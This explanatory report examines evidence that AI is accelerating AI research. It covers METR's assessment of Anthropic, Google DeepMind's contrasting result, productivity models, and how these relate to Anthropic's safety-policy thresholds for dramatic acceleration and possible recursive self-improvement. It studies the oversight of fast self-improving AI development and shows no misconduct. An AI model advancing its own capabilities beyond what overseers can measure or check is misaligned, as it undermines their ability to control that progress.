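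Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, now expects AI to automate its own research much sooner than he did before, but he is only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating. Recent gains in AI ability have added more research labour than he expected, which strengthens the feedback loop. He has changed his mind much less about chips. A doubling in the speed of progress rules out the strictest kind of compute bottleneck, but a chip shortage could still limit progress later, when there is far more AI labour for each chip.

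## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The November forecasts changed mainly because of a single investigation at Anthropic. METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because of AI. A few weeks earlier, Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own research, although AI writes most of the code at both companies.

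### What METR measured

METR's team did the work of about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data. Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR didn't have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

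The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that Anthropic's AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR's overall judgement, which covers only well-specified tasks, allows a wider range than that interval. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

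One of those choices is whether to count models that Anthropic hasn't released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise no change of pace. That interpretation is much harder to defend when the internal models are included. Adding the latest of them raised the estimate to 1.9, from the figure of about 1.7 that Anthropic had published earlier.

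The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, because the earlier rate of progress is then higher. As a made-up example, suppose a company's score rose by 19 points in the past year. If it had been rising by 10 points a year before that, progress is now 1.9 times as fast. If the true earlier rate was 13.6 points a year, progress is only 1.4 times as fast.

METR offers two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the apparent acceleration isn't real. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make its own trend the better guide. We can't tell from the public data which explanation is right, and the choice between 1.4 and 1.9 greatly affects the forecasts built on it.

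### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

A company's models can improve faster because it trains them on more chips or hires more people, so METR checked its measurement against Anthropic's records of both. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration.

A rough calculation shows why that is believable. If the usual pace is 14 ECI points a year, a pace 1.9 times as fast adds another 12.6 points. If each doubling of training compute adds four and a half points, compute would have to grow sevenfold on top of its usual four- to fivefold growth to explain the extra points. That is about 30-fold growth in one year, which would be hard to miss in the records METR saw.

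METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the estimate. METR thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) stresses that METR cites no decisive evidence of the cause.

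The table shows how AI's contribution depends on both numbers. A speed of 1 is the pace before October 2025.

| Analysis | Overall speed | Speed from AI alone if it caused 80% of the gain | Speed from AI alone if it caused 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest alternative | 1.1 | 1.08 | 1.05 |
| All developers included | 1.4 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| Main estimate | 1.9 | 1.72 | 1.45 |
| Highest alternative | 2.9 | 2.52 | 1.95 |

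The main estimate with an 80% share gives a speedup of about 1.7, which Lifland and colleagues also used in their November forecast. The 1.4 figure with a 50% share would imply that AI has made Anthropic only a fifth faster.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues for a share below 50%. If AI makes researchers more productive, they can use more experiments, so Anthropic has a strong incentive to buy more research compute. METR's confident statement is about training compute, which leaves this possibility open. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

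Software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI doubles a company's research labour and the company also doubles its research compute, both beyond their usual growth, software progress becomes twice as fast. The extra labour alone would make it only about 1.5 times as fast. By the same formula, to double software progress purely by hiring, a company would need 3.5 times as many researchers as usual, which would be obvious from its headcount.

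Whether to credit AI with the speed-up from the extra compute depends on the question. If the company would never have bought those chips without productive AI researchers to use them, AI caused the whole speed-up, though partly through spending. But the test for self-sustaining acceleration holds outside inputs fixed, so it requires subtracting the chips' contribution. Tadepalli also concludes that regulators who wanted to slow the process would do better to restrict research compute.

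### The evidence that nobody outside can see

Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and METR had the right to disclose that it had done so. METR reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could therefore publish only part of the case, the AECI trend.

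METR says that much of the hidden part had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. The finding is less likely to be wishful thinking, though, because it surprised the people who made it. METR hadn't expected to find a large acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, and Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

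The redactions matter most for judging the future of the feedback loop. METR found no obvious bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore can't check whether METR had an answer to the compute shortage, for example, or just saw no sign of a bottleneck yet. A doubling of pace also doesn't show that the loop sustains itself. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this requires each ECI point to make research about 15% more productive.

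### Just below two

Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic had become less confident of this, because its most concrete tests were no longer capturing improvements in the models.

METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was an acceleration factor just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

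Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the company's safety commitments to what its models can do, has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the threshold as requiring that progress be twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and that the increase plausibly come from AI rather than from compute or other inputs. The factor of two matters because of this policy, since research doesn't change in any important way between a speedup of 1.97 and one of 2. Anthropic has told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks the company has already crossed it.

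METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

METR had been harsher about Anthropic's previous risk report, from February. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's staff survey was weak evidence because it had a small sample, coarse answer options and a poor framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More importantly, it had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but because of other evidence. A few months later, METR's work at Anthropic focused mainly on the possibility that Anthropic had overlooked.

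### Google DeepMind's opposite result

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" in AI research. It also found that AI is automating some parts of the work while people remain involved.

*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), an article on the news site Decrypt, reports that Google DeepMind tracks its models with an internal capability index, much as Anthropic does, and that the index had been rising at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more compute and more organisational investment in the model.

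The lack of acceleration isn't due to low use of AI. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that AI writes more than three quarters of the code that the lab puts into production. In April, AI did about three quarters of the work on nearly 44% of code changes, and by September it did so on 91%. Yet around 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from a person. Engineers who correct the AI's code several times instead of writing it themselves may save some effort without finishing much sooner.

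In an interview on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities, which appeared to contradict his own company. Google had just released four Gemini 4 models in five weeks.

The two statements can both be true. Suppose each year's advance takes one and a half times as much research as the last, and AI raises the lab's research effort by the same factor. Progress then stays on its old trend, but it would have slowed without AI, so AI is a major factor in the lab's progress without accelerating it. A company can also release models more often without their ability rising any faster over the year. Kavukcuoglu gave no figure for the speed-up, so his statement is poor evidence against the October measurement, though it suggests that the lab's leaders think AI's help has become important.

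### From lines of code to faster progress

The most striking figures from AI companies describe the early steps of a process in which AI writes code, the code completes tasks, the completed tasks add up to research, and the research produces better models. Some of the gain is lost at each step, so a huge increase in code can result in a small improvement in models.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before AI agents. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because the figure measures the quantity of code rather than its quality. Most of the increase came in 2026, with code per person rising from 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025 to 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026.

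Some of the extra code adds no functionality. In METR's early experiments, developers who could use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for the same kind of task. Other code works but isn't good enough to keep. METR's *Notes* describe a study of AI solutions to a standard set of programming problems, in which the programs' maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the automatic tests. Researchers also ask AI for things they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another. These may be nice to have without speeding up work on the next model.

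Coding is also only part of a researcher's job. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to estimate how much more research an Anthropic researcher does as a result of the extra code. His simplest model is:

U = M^β

Here U is the researcher's total output relative to before, M is the factor by which code output has increased, and β is the share of time that coding used to take. If M is 8 and β is a half, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. This assumes that AI helps only with code.

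The overall speedup depends surprisingly little on how well code can substitute for other work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers would shift time to the other work once coding became easy. To still produce eight times as much code, they would need AI to make each hour of coding about 23 times as productive, and the freed time would leave them 2.75 times as productive overall. If code is a very good substitute, they would spend nearly all their time coding. AI would then need to make each hour only 4.2 times as productive to produce eight times as much code, and their total output would be about three times as high.

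The estimate is more sensitive to how valuable the code is. If AI speeds up routine code much more than important code, the estimated gain falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. If AI also uses 1.8 times as many lines to do the same job, the gain falls to about 2. Kwa also assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly, although some may write more code just because it has become fun. His central estimate is about 2.5, and he notes that some of his colleagues disagree.

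More of the gain is lost between researcher productivity and AI progress, because research also needs compute for experiments. By Greenblatt's formula, making researchers 2.5 times as productive speeds up software progress by a factor of about 1.7. Software is also only one source of better models. If it supplies half of all AI progress and chips supply the other half at their usual pace, an eightfold increase in code makes overall progress about 1.3 times as fast.

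Cotra follows the chain in the opposite direction, starting from METR's doubling.

| Step | Starting from the code, spring 2026 | Starting from METR's estimate, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Code per engineer | 8 times | – |
| Researchers' output | About 2.5 times | 4 to 9 times at first, perhaps 10 now |
| Software progress | About 1.7 times as fast | 2 to 3 times as fast |
| Overall AI progress | About 1.3 times as fast | 2 times as fast |

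Cotra argues that if only software has sped up, it must have sped up by more than the total. If labour and experimental compute matter equally for software, speeding it up 2 to 3 times requires labour to grow by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises this to about 10 because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster, so AI's help has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. A tenfold gain here means that a researcher could think, read, talk and write ten times as fast, which is different from turning each researcher into a team of ten.

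The two columns describe different dates, and Anthropic's models improved between them. The first column also leaves out any help with reading, planning or analysing results. Even so, a fourfold difference in researchers' output is large for half a year. The difference would be smaller if METR's lower figure were right. If overall progress was 1.4 times as fast and 80% of the gain was due to AI, then AI alone made progress about 1.3 times as fast, which matches the estimate based on code. This agreement may be a coincidence, since both calculations use rough inputs, but it is a reason to take the lower figure seriously.

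### What people say about their own productivity

Cotra's tenfold estimate fits informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who now put their gain from internal models at about 12 times, up from a median of four times in a March survey. But people have badly misjudged such gains before.

In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which experienced open-source developers worked on real tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

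The tools in that trial are out of date, and later results suggest that newer ones speed developers up. METR (2026) found that developers from the original group took 18% less time when using AI tools from late 2025, while newly recruited developers took 4% less. Both confidence intervals range from a clear speed-up to a 9% slowdown. METR thinks the true gain could be much larger, because the developers and tasks that benefited most from AI tended to drop out of the experiment. By mid-2026, many developers were so unwilling to work without AI that METR could no longer run this kind of trial.

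Survey estimates of the speedup depend on whether people are asked about speed or value. In a survey of engineers and researchers at various organisations, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Speed overstates value when people use AI on tasks that weren't worth doing before. Looking back, the same respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027.

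Anthropic's staff reported about twice the gain that others did in the same month. Their better models and greater practice may explain the difference. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* still considers a true fourfold gain very unlikely at that stage. Such a gain would mean that Anthropic got as much from AI as it would if every technical employee could do four hours' work in each hour, including meetings and thinking.

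Tests of what AI can do unaided avoid this problem, but their results may not carry over to real research. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic found that Claude succeeded at 76% of its hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In another test, each new model tries to make some training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast a year later. A similar speedup in real training code would make Anthropic's next training run cost a fiftieth as much as the last, so real code can't have nearly that much room for improvement.

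Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's data on automation and projected that AI would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. He was projecting AI's share of the work, and the speed of progress could rise much more or much less than that share.

The 100-fold growth in the share of OpenAI's research compute that runs coding models is evidence from an even earlier stage of the research process. It shows that the company is willing to pay for far more use of agents, but not what it gets in return. In November, OpenAI published a fuller set of measurements that separates inputs, such as spending on agents relative to staff costs, from research activity and from outputs, such as experiments run and its own version of the ECI. That separation is useful because a company can multiply its inputs long before its outputs change.

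Another way to test for a speedup is to look at discoveries, which don't depend on opinions or benchmark scores. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had accelerated them. But such records leave out the training methods that AI companies keep secret, which matter most for the feedback loop. A rise in discoveries in one field also may not carry over to another, since a computer can check bugs and proofs far more easily than new training methods.

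### Why do the companies' results differ?

Anthropic's and Google's indices use different tests, so the same improvement could bend the trend line in one but not the other. Neither company has published enough to put both sets of models on one internal scale. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Anthropic may also prepare its models more heavily for the tests in its own index, which would inflate the scores. METR's second explanation for the 1.4 figure assumes nearly the opposite, that Anthropic does less of this preparation than its rivals.

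Epoch AI's public index provides a rough check on Anthropic's own index. Anthropic's best score on Epoch's index rose from 155 in February 2026 to 174 in November. That is about 25 points a year, or 1.8 times the industry's usual 14. Opus 4.6 started two points below the trend, and excluding the gain from catching up lowers the pace to about 1.6 times the usual rate. Anthropic's faster progress therefore isn't only a product of its own index. But this comparison rests on only two models and doesn't show what caused the faster progress.

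Commercial interest doesn't easily explain what companies say about the speed-up, because it gives them reasons both to overstate and to understate it. Anthropic published its figures on coding days after filing to go public, when evidence of rapid progress would appeal to investors. But a twofold or greater speed-up could trigger its safety threshold and attract regulators, and its public estimate in August was more modest than its private one. Google has similar reasons to sound cautious in a safety report and enthusiastic in an interview. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, named AI's growing role in building AI as his first concern and called on the industry to slow down, which is hard to explain as advertising.

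Both companies also had to explain why they had models above trend. Google credited compute and organisation for Argon's score. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raised a similar possibility for Mythos Preview, which belongs to a new and larger tier of models, and warned that the jump might be temporary. METR had the records to test this at Anthropic and rejected training compute as an explanation. No outside group has done the same at Google, so the disagreement may partly reflect how carefully each claim was checked.

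AI's research abilities will probably get harder to measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are rising fast while becoming more difficult to measure. An index built on tests that models nearly always pass will tend to miss an acceleration, and when a company sees it will depend on when the company replaces its tests.

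The companies may also really be at different stages. Their shares of AI-written code are similar, over 80% at Anthropic and over 75% at Google, but Anthropic reached that level earlier. Its engineers were already merging nearly six times as much code as before in the first quarter of 2026, while at Google, AI still did most of the work on fewer than half of code changes in April. A leading model takes about three months to pretrain, and researchers have to develop its methods first, so little of the work that AI sped up at Google over the summer would have reached a finished model by October. If this delay is the main reason for the difference, Google's index should start to rise faster during 2027.
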